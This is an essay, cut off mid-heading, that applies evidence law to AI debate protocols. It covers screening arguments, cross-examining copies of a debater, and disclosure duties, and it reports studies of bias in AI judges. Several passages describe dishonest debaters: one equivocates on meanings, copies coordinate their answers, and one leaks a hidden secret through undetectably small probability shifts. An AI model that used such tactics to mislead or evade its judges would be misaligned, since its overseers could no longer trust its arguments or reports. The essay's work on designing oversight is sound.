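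Trial judges might be expected to ignore inadmissible information better than jurors do. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this at conferences for American trial judges. Each judge read several short cases and decided them without a jury. Some versions of a case included inadmissible information, which the judges either ruled out themselves or were reminded not to use.

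| Inadmissible information | Decision | Did not see it | Saw it but had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Claimant's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Claimant's private talk with a lawyer | Found for claimant | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the alleged victim of an assault | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
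| Claimant's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that a police search had uncovered | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, and the effect of the old convictions was only marginally significant. The trial judges may have ignored the search results and the confession, but the samples were too small to detect a difference of ten points reliably. Where participants ruled on the information themselves, the last column leaves out those who admitted it. Those participants probably found it more convincing than the others did, so the table may understate its influence.

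These experiments show that people struggle to ignore what they know, but not that they give it too much weight. In the private talk with his lawyer, the claimant admitted that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. A trial judge who used this admission probably reached a more accurate verdict, and the law excludes it only to protect confidential legal advice.

The research on past convictions has the same limitation. Wistrich and colleagues list several experiments in which a criminal record made mock jurors more likely to convict. In one of them, by Anthony Doob and Hershi Kirshenbaum, this happened even though the trial judge had limited how jurors could use the record. But people with records may offend more often than people without them, so researchers would need cases with known answers to show that jurors gave a record too much weight.

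If an argument should not influence the judge in an AI debate, the protocol has to remove it before the judge reads it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend something similar for courts, with one judge handling the disputes before trial and another deciding the case.

### When a rational judge benefits from exclusion

Excluding evidence can also help a judge who never misreads it. In *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012) assume that studying evidence takes effort, which jurors try to save.

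In their example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. All speeds from 0 to 100 are equally likely. An easy piece of evidence shows whether the speed was 20 or less, and a difficult one shows whether it was between 10 and 50. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict and also loses points for the effort of studying the evidence.

| Evidence studied | Chance of a wrong verdict | Cost of effort | Expected total cost |
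|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Easy only | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| Difficult only | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

The juror studies only the easy evidence, because this has the lowest total cost, and gets the verdict wrong 30% of the time. If the trial judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror does best to study the difficult evidence, and the error rate falls to 10%. The easy evidence was relevant and the juror understood it correctly. It did harm only by making the difficult evidence seem not worth studying.

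Making the easy evidence less informative can have the same benefit. If it showed only whether the speed was 10 or less, the juror would lose 45 points in total by studying it alone. The juror would then study both pieces, losing 40 points, and would never be wrong. For this reason, Lester and colleagues doubt that fixed rules can identify what to exclude, and they favour giving trial judges wide discretion. In their model, the trial judge needs to know only how informative each piece of evidence usually is and how hard it is to study, and doesn't have to examine it first. Exclusion can't help in the model if each piece makes the others more worth studying, as long as studying them together takes no more effort than studying them separately.

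At least one AI judge has behaved somewhat like this juror. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the small OpenAI model checked solutions itself much less often once a critic was added. Reading the critic's opinion took much less work than checking a solution. A protocol could withhold the critic's conclusion until the judge had recorded its own check.

### What a judge may infer from a gap

A rational fact-finder who doesn't know what evidence exists will draw conclusions from what is missing, as the arbitrator did in Shin's model. This is an old problem with excluding evidence, and the frugal juror model leaves it out. Lester and colleagues assume that the juror already knows what evidence exists and so learns nothing from its absence.

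Suppose a rule bars prosecutors from mentioning past convictions but lets the accused mention a clean record. Everyone with a clean record will mention it, so the jury can infer a past conviction from the accused's silence. The rule then hides only the details, and the jury may imagine something worse than the truth. American federal law comes close to this, because it lets the accused offer evidence of good character. To keep a subject out of a debate, a protocol has to forbid both debaters from raising it, including the one it would help.

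The judge may also notice that a passage was excluded and, if a marker shows where it was, guess what it said. The marker may even be useful evidence, if debaters who are wrong use banned arguments more often than debaters who are right. But an AI judge may misinterpret a gap. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges that had to catch outdated documents caught fewer when a line truthfully stated that the record showed no replacement.

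*Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* presents a model in which bad inferences of this kind justify exclusion. A litigant with private information decides whether to show the fact-finder a piece of hard evidence, which the litigant cannot fake. The fact-finder must interpret both the evidence and the decision to show it. If the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence appears to show, the evidence may mislead a fact-finder who reasons imperfectly about the decision to show it.

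### Can AI judges follow an instruction to ignore something?

AI judges also have difficulty ignoring what they have read. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a low score that an earlier judge had supposedly given. The researchers had chosen this score at random, but it lowered the average rating from seven of the eight models, by up to 0.7 points. The settlement demands had a similar effect on the trial judges' awards.

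Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning to disregard earlier scores. They tested it on one text with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The earlier score lowered the rating by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

The warning failed on one task but worked when GPT-4.1 had to say whether messages complied with a company's rules. Without the warning, seeing a wrong label from an earlier check reduced the model's accuracy on 219 messages from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant material out where possible.

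Naming a bias in the prompt can help an AI judge resist it. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight Google model, rose from 51% to 75% on tests of bias towards authority when the prompt described that bias. On tests of bias towards long answers, its accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when it criticised its own first verdict and judged again. But such gains are not reliable across models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several remedies on five models, and only five combinations of model and remedy brought a significant improvement on its main test, the largest being 11.5 points.

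An instruction can also overcorrect for bias. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied answers with source labels and other signs of evidence. When two answers had the same content but only one had these additions, GPT-5.5 preferred that one 86% of the time, even though it could have declared a tie. Length did not explain the preference, and source labels had some of the strongest effects.

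Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. Without them, GPT-5.5 had chosen the slightly worse answer in 50.5% of one set of comparisons because it looked better sourced. The strictest instruction reduced this to zero. The original choices were not serious errors, since human annotators saw almost no difference in quality between those answers. The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers with at least 93% accuracy.

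But they also began to declare ties between answers of clearly different quality. In these pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the answer that included citations skipped or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators had agreed in 91 of 100 cases that the complete answer was better. Missing this difference would be serious in AI debate, where the honest debater may have pointed out exactly that missing step.

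Rewriting the answers worked better than telling the judge what to ignore. One call to a model removed the citation styling but kept a record of the reasoning, including unsupported claims and missing steps. A second call compared the rewritten versions without seeing the originals and chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

Some arguments that sway people may not need to be kept from an AI judge. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that AI models ignored legally irrelevant sympathy for a party, while human judges could be swayed by it. A list of banned arguments borrowed from jury trials would therefore include some that don't mislead an AI judge. It would also miss some things that do, such as a convincing source label.

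### Screening a debate

A protocol could remove an argument before the judge sees it as follows:

1. A debater writes a speech.
2. The opponent may object to a passage and name the rule that it breaks.
3. A separate model, the screener, rules on the objection and deletes or rewords the passage if necessary. It can also act without an objection.
4. The debater may submit a new version that makes the same point in an acceptable way.
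5. The judge reads only the edited speech and never learns of the objection.

The last step matters because Steblay and colleagues found in their review that unsuccessful objections made the disputed evidence more influential. Courts also try to settle such disputes out of the jury's hearing.

If a forbidden argument reaches the judge, designers can discard the verdict and give a fresh copy of the model the debate with that argument removed. Using two human judges, as Wistrich and colleagues propose, is expensive because the second has to learn the case from the beginning, whereas a fresh AI judge takes one more run. Designers must also remove any later reference to the argument, because a reply such as "my source's criminal record is irrelevant" would reveal it to the new judge.

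Rewording an argument preserves more information than deleting it and can expose some tricks. In the iceberg debate described earlier, a screener that replaced "the iceberg" with whichever meaning made each step true would reveal that the steps don't connect. But a screener that rewords a muddled argument may add a step that the debater never gave, which is why the list of missing steps in Zhao and colleagues' method is important.

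Checking quotations is the simplest form of screening. Courts require authentication: whoever offers a document must show that it is what they claim. In a debate, a program can compare each quotation with the source and mark it as genuine only if the words match, as the software did in the New York University experiment. Because the check involves no judgement, even a persuasive debater can't influence the result.

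A genuine quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out the next sentence. American courts let the opponent have the rest of a statement introduced when fairness calls for it. A debate protocol could similarly let the opponent extend any quotation without using up its own word limit. A "verified" label also shows only that the source contains the words, not that they are true. Source labels strongly influenced the AI judges, so this one might make a false statement more credible to them.

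### Who checks the screener?

More ambitious screening needs a model that can recognise manipulative arguments, but that model may have the same weaknesses as the judge. If jargon sways the judge, it may also sway a screener built from the same model. The detective-story experiment showed that human judges don't reliably recognise manipulation either. A screener much more capable than the judge might do better, but designers would then have to trust a model whose work they can't easily check.

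A screener can also decide a debate by removing one side's best argument. In court, appeals are a weak check on this power. In 1990, when American federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year, appeals courts reversed only thirty verdicts because of errors about evidence, according to a study that Wistrich and colleagues cite. The trial judge had wrongly admitted evidence in sixteen of those cases and wrongly excluded it in fourteen.

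Designers of AI debate can check a screener more thoroughly. On questions with known answers, they can run each debate with and without the screener, and keep a screening rule only if it makes verdicts more accurate. They can also count how often the screener removes passages from debaters who are right. But the results may not carry over to other kinds of questions, including the ones that matter most, which have no known answers.

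Even a fairly accurate screener can do more harm than good if most arguments are sound. Suppose 900 arguments out of 1,000 are sound and 100 are misleading, and the screener removes 90% of the misleading ones and 10% of the sound ones, which is 90 of each. If each misleading argument is like the one that took the judge to 86%, removing it brings the judge's belief 16 points closer to the truth. But if each sound argument should have taken the judge from 50% to 80%, removing it leaves the judge 30 points further from the truth. The screener then does almost twice as much harm as good. If it removed only 1% of the sound arguments, the benefit would be about five times the harm.

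Mistakes of this kind are likely because some true arguments look just like forbidden ones. A ban on attacking a source's character would stop a debater from revealing that a study's author invented the data. A ban on technical language would make some mathematical objections impossible to state. Rewording such arguments would lose less than deleting them. "The author is a liar" could become "the author reported measurements that nobody made", which the opponent can answer and the judge may be able to check.

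## Does cross-examination expose false claims?

A protocol can let the opponent question whoever made a misleading argument, instead of keeping the argument from the judge. John Henry Wigmore, an influential American writer on evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Griffin (2024) points out in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* that Wigmore also thought it "almost equally powerful for the creation of false impressions", a remark that people quote much less often.

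Cross-examination might make testimony more accurate by getting witnesses to correct their mistakes. It might also help the fact-finder decide whom to believe, even if no witness corrects anything. The first effect can also occur without the second, because a witness may admit to a weakness that the jury then ignores.

### What questioning does to a witness's answers

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some students watched alone. Others watched in pairs, unknowingly saw slightly different versions, and discussed the video afterwards. The pairs remembered it less accurately. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister questioned everyone and tried to change their accounts on four points to help an imaginary client. Nearly three-quarters of the students changed their account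 on at least one point. They changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and their statements became 26% less accurate. The students who had watched alone also lost their advantage over the pairs, though a sample of 22 could easily hide a real difference.

Children change their answers more often under cross-examination. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews an experiment in which Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child four yes-or-no questions about the visit. Eight months after that, the children watched a recording of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, if a child remembered trying on handcuffs, the interviewer might claim that somebody had told them to say so. Eighty-five percent of the children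 changed at least one answer, and a third of them changed all four. They changed right answers as readily as wrong ones and ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better, since they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But they still changed 43% of their right answers. In another experiment, some children answered the original questions a second time instead of being cross-examined. Their accuracy also fell, but it fell several times more among the children who were cross-examined.

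The children still remembered what had happened. When a different adult repeated the original questions a week after the cross-examination, their accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had changed their answers to agree with the questioner, so the changed answers were poor evidence of what they remembered.

These experiments test the effect of challenging every answer, whereas a lawyer may have good reason to challenge a particular one. Zajac and colleagues also describe a small study in which experienced trial lawyers cross-examined twelve young children after an interviewer had repeatedly suggested false details to them. Many of the children who had come to believe the false details gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

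Two experiments published in 2022 tested which kinds of cross-examination question make adults' answers less accurate. In one, 181 people watched a series of photographs of a theft and answered 20 simple questions. Three to five days later, most of them answered a mix of simple and cross-examination-style questions. Questions with negatives, such as "Is it not true that the car was red?", made their answers less accurate, but leading questions, which push the witness towards a particular answer, did not. In the other experiment, with 352 people, the leading questions always pushed towards a wrong answer, yet people answered them more accurately than simple ones.

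In the experiment with 181 people, those who were cross-examined changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. About 77% of their original answers were right, so out of 100 answers, about 25 would change from right to wrong and about 12 from wrong to right, leaving around 64 right. At these rates, cross-examination makes testimony more accurate only if more than about 38% of the original answers are wrong.

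The questioning did not cause all of this decline. Accuracy also fell, from 73% to 65%, among thirty people who answered only simple questions both times. Some people who were asked a negative question probably remembered the detail correctly but did not know whether to answer yes or no. A debate protocol can avoid that problem by requiring plain questions and letting debaters answer in their own words.

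### Can the fact-finder tell who is right?

Many mistaken witnesses are sincere. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) describes a 1998 experiment in which 352 people watched security footage of a gunman and then picked somebody from a set of photographs that did not include him, so they were all wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good. You identified the actual suspect." Those people became more certain of their choice and remembered having a better view of the gunman.

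Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination helps people see through this false confidence. They recruited accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses and told some of them that they had chosen correctly. Another 128 people watched the testimony, either with or without a cross-examination. Most witnesses admitted under questioning that the feedback might have influenced some or all of their recollections. But people who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

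With 128 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, a plausible explanation for the result is that an accurate witness who had received the same praise would have to make the same admission, so the admission gives the fact-finder a reason for caution without showing which witnesses are wrong.

Preparing witnesses can help them answer accurately. Medical Xpress' *Guidance on cross-examination improves accuracy of witness testimony* (2010) describes an experiment by researchers at the Universities of Liverpool and Leeds in which more than 50 people watched a staged crime and then faced courtroom questioning. Those who had received guidance on cross-examination made fewer errors on complex questions. But preparation can also make a mistaken witness more convincing. In 1981, Wells and colleagues warned some witnesses to a staged theft that a defence lawyer would look for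 inconsistencies, and told them to rehearse their answers. Among witnesses who had identified the wrong person, those who had prepared were more confident than those who had not.

Expert witnesses resemble AI debaters more closely than eyewitnesses do, because the judge or jury usually lacks the knowledge to check their claims. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises two experiments by Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera (2019) on an expert who had given an intelligence test. In some versions, the expert had used a test that gives inconsistent results. In others, the expert knew what result to expect, which could have biased the score.

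In one of the experiments, 192 mock jurors read or heard a trial in which the cross-examination either raised these problems or did not. In one version, the expert admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. The questioning did not help jurors tell good testing from bad. Chorn and Kovera acknowledge that a different cross-examination might have worked, but could not see what else a lawyer could have added.

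In the other experiment, 111 judges said whether they would admit the evidence, and 95 lawyers said whether they would try to exclude it. The quality of the testing made no difference to either decision, although the lawyers rated the less reliable test lower. Exclusion may therefore be no better than cross-examination at guarding against technical flaws.

Cross-examination did help jurors in two earlier studies where the expert's research lacked a control group, meaning a comparison group that did not receive the treatment. Most people can probably see why this flaw matters once someone points it out. In AI debate, too, a critic may need to reduce the dispute to something the judge can understand and check, rather than just name a flaw.

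Griffin argues that courts rely on cross-examination to detect lies partly because they put too much faith in how witnesses behave. American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's manner, but a 2003 review of 116 studies found that nonverbal cues are mostly unrelated to lying. People judged honesty better from recordings or transcripts than from pictures alone. They also detected lies better than chance when witnesses wore veils, perhaps because they paid more attention to the words.

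An AI debater that communicates only in text has no demeanour for the judge to misread. But its opponent can still make it commit to a detail and then expose a contradiction, which Griffin considers the most effective technique. This works best on invented stories, and many of the witnesses behind wrongful convictions believed what they said. Griffin notes that nobody has traced any of the hundreds of American convictions overturned by DNA evidence to an out-of-court statement by someone the defence could not cross-examine. Courts already exclude many such statements, however, so this is weaker evidence against the hearsay rule than it may seem.

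Griffin also criticises courts for treating the chance to ask questions as enough, whatever the answers. In a Louisiana murder case, a witness accused the defendant in a recorded statement and then lost his memory in an unrelated accident. At trial he could say little beyond his age and address. The court still admitted the recording, because the witness had appeared and the defence could question him. A debate protocol would have the same gap if it let debaters ask questions but attached no consequence to a failure to answer.

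### When questioning replaces the search for evidence

Letting the parties cross-examine each other may lead even a perfectly rational fact-finder to worse decisions, according to a model in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026). In the model, a claimant has to prove a claim to an arbitrator. There is always one suggestive piece of evidence and sometimes a second, decisive piece. Each side spends resources searching and finds either all of the evidence or none. Both sides can hide evidence, but neither can forge it.

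If the claimant produces only suggestive evidence in his own favour, the arbitrator has to consider whether he is hiding decisive evidence that favours the defendant. The defendant would produce that evidence if he had it, but his search may have failed. The defendant can instead cross-examine the claimant, but this is an imperfect test for hidden evidence because some honest claimants fail it and some dishonest ones pass.

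The defendant wants as many claimants as possible to fail, so he chooses the harshest test that the arbitrator will still take seriously. It is so harsh that failing it leaves the arbitrator exactly undecided, and the defendant then wins because the claimant has the burden of proof.

In Fluet and Lanzi's main numerical example, some claimants produce only the favourable suggestive piece of evidence while the defendant produces nothing. The figures imply that about 510 of every 1,000 such claimants would fail cross-examination, and that half of those 510 deserve to win. Without cross-examination, the arbitrator would have found for all 510. Ruling against them corrects about 255 wrong verdicts and creates about 255 new ones, so cross-examination has no direct effect on accuracy.

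Cross-examination does harm by giving both sides less reason to look for evidence. The claimant is less likely to win with good evidence, and the defendant can win by questioning the claimant instead.

| Procedure | Claimant finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest claimants who fail | Claimants hiding evidence who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
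| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

Redirect examination lets the claimant's own lawyer ask more questions after cross-examination. If the defendant's test was too harsh, these questions can show that failing it meant little, so the defendant does better to choose a fairer test. Only about 120 of 1,000 such claimants then fail, and roughly three-quarters of those deserve to lose. The arbitrator could get the same result by asking the same questions, if they were available.

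Redirect doesn't always make cross-examination worthwhile. Fluet and Lanzi also tried a set of questions that more often suggested concealment than honesty. With those questions, 71.7% of decisions were correct with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect, both lower than with no cross-examination. These percentages depend on invented search costs. The model also assumes that people answer every question truthfully, so it covers hidden evidence but not lies.

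AI debaters may likewise learn to cast more doubt on their opponents if training rewards only winning and casting doubt is easier than finding evidence. Letting the questioned debater reply would reduce the reward for misleading questions. Designers could also measure whether debaters find less evidence when they can cross-examine.

### Questioning copies that cannot confer

An AI debater can be copied, which allows a kind of cross-examination that no court could carry out. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed, a debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier and puts a short question about it to a copy of the opponent, restored to its state when it wrote the passage. The copy has no information about what has happened since or which part of its argument is under attack. The questioner can put the same question to about ten separate copies and show the judge whichever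 answer it likes. A human witness, by contrast, hears each question in turn and can adapt later answers to fit earlier ones. Courts try to get some of the same benefit by keeping witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. Part of the argument is that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". This is true only if the range includes 5, but the debater has already counted 5 among the smaller primes. Asked what "between" means, a copy of the debater has to choose:

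- If the range includes 5, the honest debater objects that the argument counts 5 twice.
- If the range excludes 5, the honest debater objects that it contains only one prime, 7.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The same method works on the shifting meaning of "the iceberg" described earlier. A copy might refuse to answer or call the question badly framed. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and show the judge any further evasion. A debater that won't say whether it accepts a claim should be barred from relying on that claim later, which gives it a reason to answer.

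Suppose each copy of a dishonest debater picks one of two meanings at random. Five copies will all give the same answer only 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). But honest debaters also make mistakes. If an honest debater misstates its meaning in 2% of its answers, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An opponent who can choose which answers to show will find that mistake and present it as a contradiction.

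Showing the judge all ten answers solves much of this problem. The judge could count a debater as inconsistent only if at least two of the ten answers differ from the majority. This rule would catch the random liar 98% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest debater less than 2% of the time.

These figures assume that slips are rare and independent. If a question is ambiguous, half of an honest debater's copies might read it one way and half the other. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues worried that a debater could exploit this by asking something so obscure that honest copies would disagree. AI models can also change their answers for trivial reasons, as Suttle and Lillis's AI judges did when the parties swapped places. The most consistent of those judges slipped 11% of the time. An honest debater that slipped as often would break the two-in-ten rule in about 30% of cases,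 so designers would have to measure the slip rate before choosing a rule.

A dishonest debater may not answer at random either, since copies of one model might all choose the same meaning without communicating. But the honest debater is usually another copy of that model, so it can predict the meaning and attack whichever step that meaning makes false. To avoid this, the dishonest copies would have to choose the same meaning without the honest copy being able to predict it.

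Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't privately agree on one. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, a state in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy. If so, training might never settle. They also worry that a dishonest debater could use the questioning to cause delay and confusion.

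Questioning copies is best suited to catching a debater that changes its story, because copies that share a false belief will all give the same false answer. A sincere but mistaken eyewitness can likewise tell a consistent story. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples but did not report how often it worked. Their debaters were all human and couldn't be copied, so they proposed teams of two in which one partner would wait outside and later answer from the other's notes, but they had not tested this version.

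### What the theorems prove

In theory, cross-examining copies greatly extends what debate can settle. Without it, even perfect play settles only the problems in PSPACE, the class described earlier, because the judge has to read every disputed statement. The debaters therefore can't argue precisely about an object too long to describe in the debate. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends the range to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but which a computer could check in exponential time once written out.

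For example, suppose a short formula describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and Alice claims the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. The colouring is too long to write out, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice for the colours of individual regions. If her claim is false and the copies all use the same colouring, two neighbouring regions must match, and Bob can ask about those two. If the copies make up colours as they go, Bob can ask several of them about the same region and get different answers. Either way, the judge has to read only a few words.

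However, Bob has to know where the colouring fails. The proof assumes he can search all 2¹⁰⁰ regions and predict how Alice's copies will answer. A real debater can't do this, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A theorem that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024 asks much less of the debaters. It concerns questions that people could settle by following a long procedure that includes many small human judgements. For instance, the procedure might assess thousands of documents one at a time. The protocol, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out in detail, works as follows:

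1. Alice states the probability that the next step of the procedure will come out as "yes".
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number. The two numbers together determine whether the step counts as a "yes", with the probability Alice stated.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples that one step repeatedly, using human judgements where it calls for them, and Alice loses if her figure was too far off.
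4. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The copies supply the random numbers without seeing how the debate is going, so neither debater can choose a number that favors its side.

If the claim is true, an honest Alice can win at least two-thirds of the time whatever Bob does. Computer scientists call the protocol "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The debaters' work grows only polynomially, and the judge examines at most one step. The number of samples depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors, not on the number of steps.

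Even at the lowest sensitivity that Holland and colleagues consider, their formula still needs about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The theorem shows that the amount of human supervision need not grow with the length of the procedure, but a usable version would require far smaller constants.

### Steering the judge without losing the debate

These theorems concern whether the verdict is right. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can defend a true answer and still influence the judge's other beliefs. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that proves the danger and also suggests poor maintenance. Every statement may be accurate, in which case cross-examination would expose no false claims.

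They analyse this mathematically in the doubly efficient protocol. Alice has a yes-or-no secret unrelated to the question. She adds a tiny amount to every probability she reports if the secret is "yes" and subtracts it if the secret is "no". A single report reveals almost nothing, but many together can reveal the secret. Similarly, if a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, one toss barely helps to tell which, but after 10,000 tosses the more common side gives the right answer about 98% of the time.

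Bob can't successfully object to a small enough shift, because each report is within the error the protocol allows. Holland and colleagues prove that such shifts change Alice's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information she can reveal grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until she has revealed the whole secret. At the lowest sensitivity, the proof covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, so revealing much this way could take millions of steps. Choosing among true arguments in ordinary language may steer a judge much faster, but their theorem doesn't measure that.

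One proposal lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over a series of recent steps as well as her error on a single step. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not a constant shift, so averaging over 100 steps lets Bob detect a shift about ten times smaller than he could from a single step. In the version analysed, an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose constant shift is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work because checking the average means examining every step in the series.

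This test catches only a steady shift in one direction. Alice could presumably avoid it by alternating the direction in a pattern the judge knew how to read. The bridge argument has no numbers to average. Bob's best response would probably be to present evidence of other causes, such as a design fault, but he can do so only if he knows the evidence exists.

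## Should debaters have to disclose what they know?

A debater who knows of evidence like the bridge's design fault won't mention it if silence helps its case. Courts have the same problem with litigants, who often hold documents that would defeat their own case. Courts deal with this through discovery, which requires each side to show the other relevant material before the hearing.

### What litigants must hand over

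In an American federal civil suit, each side must name the witnesses and documents it may use to support its case. It can then demand relevant documents from the other side, send written questions, and question witnesses under oath before the trial. Privileged material is exempt, and the effort must be proportionate to what is at stake. In England, an ordinary disclosure order also covers documents that harm a party's own case, even if the opponent doesn't know to ask for them.

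American prosecutors have a separate duty to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, which the Supreme Court set out in *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery and murder but said his companion had done the killing. The prosecution withheld from Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion admitted this. The Court held that withholding favourable evidence is unconstitutional if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Prison Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* describes a clear violation, the Ulett case, in which a prosecutor set a video recording aside and told the jury that none existed.

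The prosecutor decides whether a piece of evidence is favourable to the defence and important enough to disclose, and a prosecutor who is sure of the accused's guilt may think it is neither. An AI protocol that told debaters to disclose "anything that hurts your case" would have the same weakness.

If one side withholds or destroys evidence, the fact-finder may be free to assume that the evidence was bad for that side. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The court told the jury to value them as stones of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise. American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records, because people also lose files through carelessness. These courts let a jury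 presume that the records were bad for the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

American juries are also not allowed to hold an accused person's silence at trial against them. An AI debater has no right to silence, so a protocol can place the same duty to disclose on both sides.

### Can a sceptical judge do without a duty?

A duty to disclose might be unnecessary if fact-finders always assumed the worst about whatever a party withheld. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this is true in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a claimant has lost $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, each equally likely, and holds a document that proves the amount. The claimant can hide the document but can't forge one. The judge awards the average loss of claimants who would behave the same way.

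A judge who saw nothing suspicious in silence would award a silent claimant $3,000, so claimants who had lost $4,000 or $5,000 would show their documents. The claimants still silent would have lost $3,000 or less, an average of $2,000, so those who had lost $3,000 would show theirs too. That would leave losses of $1,000 and $2,000, an average of $1,500, so claimants who had lost $2,000 would also show theirs. Only those who had lost $1,000 would have nothing to gain by speaking. The judge could therefore infer a $1,000 loss from silence, and would learn every claimant's loss without any rule requiring disclosure.

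People often don't follow this reasoning to the end. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a similar game with secret numbers from 1 to 5. When one player hid the number, the other usually guessed too high. Milgrom and Roberts found that an opponent can make up for a judge's naivety if both parties know the facts and their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one will reveal whatever the other hides. Two debaters with the same sources come close to meeting these conditions.

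The argument also fails if the judge can't tell whether the claimant has a document. Fluet and Lanzi, whose model of cross-examination depends on this uncertainty, trace the point to 1985 work by Ronald Dye. Suppose that 50 of 100 claimants have no document, and that their losses average $3,000. The other 50 have documents, ten for each amount. If those who lost $1,000 or $2,000 hide their documents, 70 claimants are silent, and their losses total $180,000. The judge awards each of them the average, $2,571. Only claimants who lost $3,000 or more get a larger award by showing their documents, and they already do so, so nobody has a reason to change.

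| Claimants who hold a document | Losses they hide | Award to a silent claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None that silence would improve | $1,000 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $1,714 |
| 50% | $1,000 and $2,000 | $2,571 |
| 10% | $1,000 and $2,000 | $2,936 |

When half of the claimants hold a document, a claimant who hides a $1,000 loss gains $1,571. As a result, claimants who really have no document receive $429 too little on average.

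Discovery helps by establishing what evidence each side holds. In AI debate, software can log every document a debater opens, so the judge can know whether a silent debater had evidence to present. But the log doesn't record what the debater noticed. If a debater spots a weak step in its own proof and stays silent, the judge can't distinguish it from a debater that missed the flaw. And if neither debater can find the flaw, as in an obfuscated argument, neither can disclose it.

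### What happened when prosecutors opened their files

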